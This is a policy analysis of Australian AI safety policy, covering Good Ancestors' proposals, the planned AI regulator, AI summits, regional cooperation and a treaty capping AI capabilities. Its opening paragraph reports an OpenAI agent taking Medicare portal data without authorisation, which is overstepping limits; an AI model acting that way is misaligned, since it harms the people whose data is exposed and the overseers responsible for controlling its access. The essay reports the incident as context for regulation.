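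On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the American network ABC News. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, proposed legal standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia and a regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk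 assessments and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks. The government has promised significant penalties but has not set them.

Albanese's proposal differs somewhat from the guardrails the government dropped. Husic's proposal covered high-risk uses of AI, whereas Albanese's is aimed at the companies that build the most capable models, which is closer to the gap Sadler had described. It also resembles what Sadler's charity, Good Ancestors, had requested seven weeks before the breach. The charity's 30 April submission on the security of critical infrastructure, *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), called for mandatory transparency from frontier developers, including their safety frameworks and test results, and for a system of incident reporting. It suggested that reporting could begin voluntarily, so Albanese went further on this point.

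In Monash University's *Monash experts* (2026), Chetan Arora, who works on requirements for AI agents, called the proposal a good first step but noted that reporting reveals a breach only after it has happened. He wanted companies to document what each agent may do unsupervised and to make agents stop when a system denies them access. His colleague Geoff Webb wanted the law to make developers and deployers clearly responsible for what their systems do. Sadler's campaign had asked for clear liability in 2025 as part of an AI Act.

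The campaign can claim less credit for the November proposals than for the institute. The government presented them as a response to the Medicare breach, and unions had been calling for legislated protections and a strong regulator since 2024, according to ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. Still, Good Ancestors had asked for similar rules before the breach. The new duties are to form part of the AI standards legislation, which the government expects to introduce in early 2027. That will be the first serious test of Sadler's warning about American retaliation, since most of the companies that would have to comply are American.

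## Hosting a summit, helping the region and seeking a treaty

Nearly all the international proposals in Good Ancestors' 2025 *Australian AI Policy White Paper* need other governments to agree, so they are harder than creating an institute or proposing duties for AI companies, which Australia could do alone. The paper recommends that Australia attend the Indian summit, bid to host the next one with safety back on the agenda, and create an institute that would "aid regional partners". For 2026 and beyond, it suggests a global treaty that would cap what AI systems can do, share the benefits of AI and keep AI companies from becoming more powerful than countries.

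These are the organisation's proposals, and Sadler seems to have said little about them himself. Australians for AI Safety listed hosting a summit among the practical ways to build trust in its release about the paper on 14 May 2025, but it quoted Sadler on adoption, the economy and the threats that new models might help to create.

### Public support for Australian leadership

The white paper's web page puts public support for Australian leadership on AI governance at 94%, with no footnote, although the three percentages beside it have them. In March 2025, the campaign had said in its release in Journal of Cyber Policy that 8 in 10 Australians thought the country should lead international AI governance, a figure it attributed to a 2024 survey.

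The other results in the release match those of the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), which the University of Queensland ran online between 18 January and 5 February 2024. The researchers questioned 1,141 adults, set quotas for gender, age and state, and adjusted the results to the census. But the two published figures for this survey differ, and neither is 94%. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, wrote that nine in ten wanted Australia to play a leading role in international efforts to regulate AI development. Perhaps the two figures come from differently worded questions, or one is a slip.

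In a second SARA survey, of 933 people, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). That was a different question, and the technical report dates from November 2025, six months after the white paper, so it cannot be the source. The 94% is best left out of any argument, and "at least eight in ten" is the safer claim.

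That is still a lot of support, but it may not be strong, because people can easily want their country to lead when nobody has told them what it would have to spend or give up. The survey also has links to the AI safety movement. A fund for effective altruism projects paid for it, and Noetel and Saeri later appeared beside Sadler in the campaign's publicity. Research from Melbourne Business School provides some separate support, since 76% of Australians in its study expected international laws and regulation of AI. But wanting such rules does not mean wanting Australia to lead in writing them, and 90% of the respondents did not know of any Australian law or policy on AI.

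### What a host can do

A summit's host chooses its name, guests and programme, and leads the drafting of the declaration. France used these powers to move the Paris summit away from frontier risks, so a later host could presumably move one back. Australia would have been a credible candidate because it had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and sat on the Paris steering committee. As host, it could, for example, have presented the international scientific report on AI safety to the heads of government, rather than at a side event as in Paris.

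A summit host cannot make the United States sign, and an agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without the country that builds most of it. The United States did sign India's declaration in February 2026, but according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration included no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Even a weak text does not guarantee an American signature, since the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which was also non-binding. An Australian host that wanted to return to Bletchley's language would probably have had to choose between a strong text and a full list of signatories.

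The better argument for hosting is that a summit can be useful without unanimous agreement. Ministers who have to respond in public to evidence about loss of control may go home and act on it. It is hard to say whether that is worth the expense, and Bletchley, the obvious precedent, took place under a different American administration.

### Australia at the India summit

Australia followed the first part of the advice and went to New Delhi, this time with a minister. The Australian Government's *Visit to India to promote Australia's National AI Plan* said Charlton would speak about workers, promote Australia as a place to invest in "sustainable AI infrastructure", and meet technology companies and his counterparts from the United States, Britain, Canada and India. The announcement mentioned the new safety institute as a way of working with like-minded partners on safety, but did not include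 any aim of changing the summit's agenda.

In *Speech to AI Summit*, Charlton told the story of Australia's sheep shearers, who feared in the 1880s that mechanical shears would destroy their livelihoods. They organised, went on strike in the 1890s and helped bring about the Labor Party. In Charlton's telling, the machines eventually raised wages because workers had won a say in how the gains were shared, and he wanted workers to have the same influence over AI. He used the word "safety" three times, twice about working conditions and once in a list of decisions too important to leave to executives or engineers. He did not mention frontier models, misuse or loss of control.

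Still, the speech called workers' influence "a precondition for sustainable adoption", much as Good Ancestors describes safety measures. Charlton's concern for workers is legitimate, but he could have raised safety as well. Australia did do some safety work in New Delhi, through the memorandum with Canada rather than in the speech.

Australia also signed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China, Russia and Britain. ThePrint (2026) reports 88 signatory countries, whereas Daily Sabah reports 86 countries and two international organisations. Daily Sabah's count is probably right, because ThePrint's own list includes the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The declaration has seven pillars, and Bhavsar's summary of them in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) includes wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and "secure and trusted systems". Safety was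 therefore one subject among several, roughly as in Paris.

Another group, PauseAI Australia, had asked the delegation for much more. It is part of an international movement that wants to halt development of the most dangerous AI systems until safeguards exist, and it supported the petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, launched on 31 January 2026. The organisers complained that economic interests had sidelined safety in Paris, and Good Ancestors implied something similar. They asked the delegates to argue publicly for binding safety standards and for "red lines" against systems that improve themselves uncontrollably, systematically deceive people or enable catastrophic misuse. Charlton called for neither in his speech.

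The petition's page showed 6,796 signatures by August 2026, but PauseAI says the campaign produced 2,000 signatures and 2,000 emails to policymakers. The lower signature count may be an earlier one. PauseAI ran the campaign alongside groups in 14 other countries, and nothing suggests that Sadler took part in it.

### The next hosts

Australia does not appear to have bid for the summit after India's. On 19 February 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host it in the first half of 2027, and Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. Switzerland had expressed interest before the Indian summit and settled its financing the month before. An Australian government that wanted 2027 would have needed to start preparing in 2025, soon after it received the white paper. (Melbourne did win an event called The AI Summit for September 2026, but the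 announcement by the Premier of Victoria (2026) describes a commercial conference held jointly with Data Center World.)

With those two years taken, Australia could not host before 2029 unless a host withdrew. If transformative AI arrives as early as Good Ancestors thinks it may, 2029 would be too late to achieve many of the white paper's aims. Australia would do better to press for safety as a participant in Geneva.

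Switzerland's plans offer mixed prospects for such an effort. The Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) promises attention to international law, fundamental rights, innovation and the opportunities of AI, but does not mention frontier risks. However, BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports an emphasis on commonly accepted global rules, and Parmelin urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers do not control AI governance. A country that wants rules for frontier AI could build on that emphasis. Switzerland has also shown that a host does not need to be a leader in AI, although it could offer Geneva's long history of international diplomacy.

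### Helping the region

The regional proposal depends least on the great powers. An Australian institute could test models in the languages and settings of neighbouring countries, train officials there and share warnings about new dangers. A paper from Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship*, a research programme held in 2024–25, goes further, proposing that Australia found a national institute and then expand it into a Regional AI Safety Initiative, which would coordinate responses across the Asia-Pacific and help neighbours build their own capacity. The programme's other paper argues that Pacific island nations could influence global rules on AI safety by voting together at the United Nations, as they have done effectively on climate change. Good Ancestors notes that both papers give their authors' opinions and are not necessarily its policy.

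Australia now has an institute, but it has a small budget and plenty of work to do at home. Singapore already leads some of the network's joint testing, so Australia could be more useful in the Pacific, where no country belongs to the network.

A harder problem is that Australia's neighbours may have different priorities. Participants in the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, discussed the risks of a widening technological gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). A small state with barely any access to advanced AI could reasonably care more about getting it than about limiting it. A Pacific voting bloc would make its own demands, and Australia could not count on its support. Australia might earn more trust by offering technical help on problems its neighbours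 choose, such as scams or unreliable public services, than by asking for votes.

### A treaty to cap AI

The treaty is the most ambitious and least developed proposal. According to the white paper, a treaty could stop anyone from building systems that "dramatically exceed human cognitive capabilities". Good Ancestors returned to the idea in its August 2025 submission on the national cyber security strategy. It asked Australia to negotiate with "like-minded nations" on capability ceilings, ways to share the benefits, and limits on corporate power that could exceed the authority of states.

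A cap needs a definition of the forbidden level, a way to measure it and someone with the right to check. Good Ancestors does not name an inspector in its outline of the treaty. The PauseAI petition describes one possible system, in which a new international body would work with national authorities, states would register and supervise large training runs, manufacturers would make AI chips traceable, and governments would jointly punish violators. The system relies on the fact that training the most advanced AI currently takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

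But supervising chips limits AI models' abilities only indirectly. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so any threshold based on computing would have to keep falling and would eventually cover ordinary research. Testing the models themselves would be more direct. Evaluators would need access during training, though, since a model may become dangerous before it is finished. The institutes that could do this work would also have to agree on what result should stop a project.

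Verification might be manageable in one respect, because so few countries develop frontier AI. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* puts about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity in the United States and China. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. A treaty between them could therefore restrain nearly all frontier development, but one among Australia's like-minded partners would restrain almost none of it without the United States.

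The United States and China would each have to give up the chance of winning the race. A government might accept that if it feared losing, or feared a system that neither side could control, more than it valued winning. It would also need great confidence that the other was not cheating, since cheating could bring lasting dominance. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing is a start, but the United States rejected global governance in New Delhi, so a treaty is still far off. Benefit-sharing might win over countries without frontier companies, but the two leading countries would have to give away more. Limits on corporate power would be awkward too. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing* describes presidents flanked by technology executives when Donald Trump visited China, though its main point is that Australia was missing from the picture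 while the two powers settled who may buy advanced chips.

Others have looked for ways around this weakness. The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* also favours a comprehensive treaty that would distribute AI's windfalls, and suggests that Australia could gain influence from the minerals and renewable energy that the AI industry needs. In BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, policy experts in Ottawa propose that middle powers act together, possibly under Canada's leadership, partly because they doubt American good faith. A coalition could draft a text and agree on tests before the great powers were ready to join. However, members such as Australia would struggle to press the United States to stop improving its best models while also asking for continued access to them.

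A narrower proposal followed in September 2025 in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), which presents the expert survey of which Sadler was lead author. It compares the American and Chinese race for AGI with the nuclear arms race and recommends that Australia use diplomacy to "counsel caution" and seek to de-escalate. Australia could do this without inspectors or an agreed ceiling, and it has some standing to do so as a close ally of the United States that trades heavily with China. The comparison has limits, because governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, whereas private companies build frontier AI and sell it for everyday use.

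In its August submission, Good Ancestors also asked for two measures that Australia could take without waiting for either power. The first was to require compliance with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which Australia had endorsed but not written into law, and to say publicly when a company appeared to be in breach. The second was to set capability benchmarks in advance and tighten security when AI systems passed them, if necessary by temporarily restricting their deployment. Such restrictions would give Australia practice in deciding what level of capability is too high, a decision that any treaty with a cap would require, though they would not stop a company from building a dangerous model overseas.
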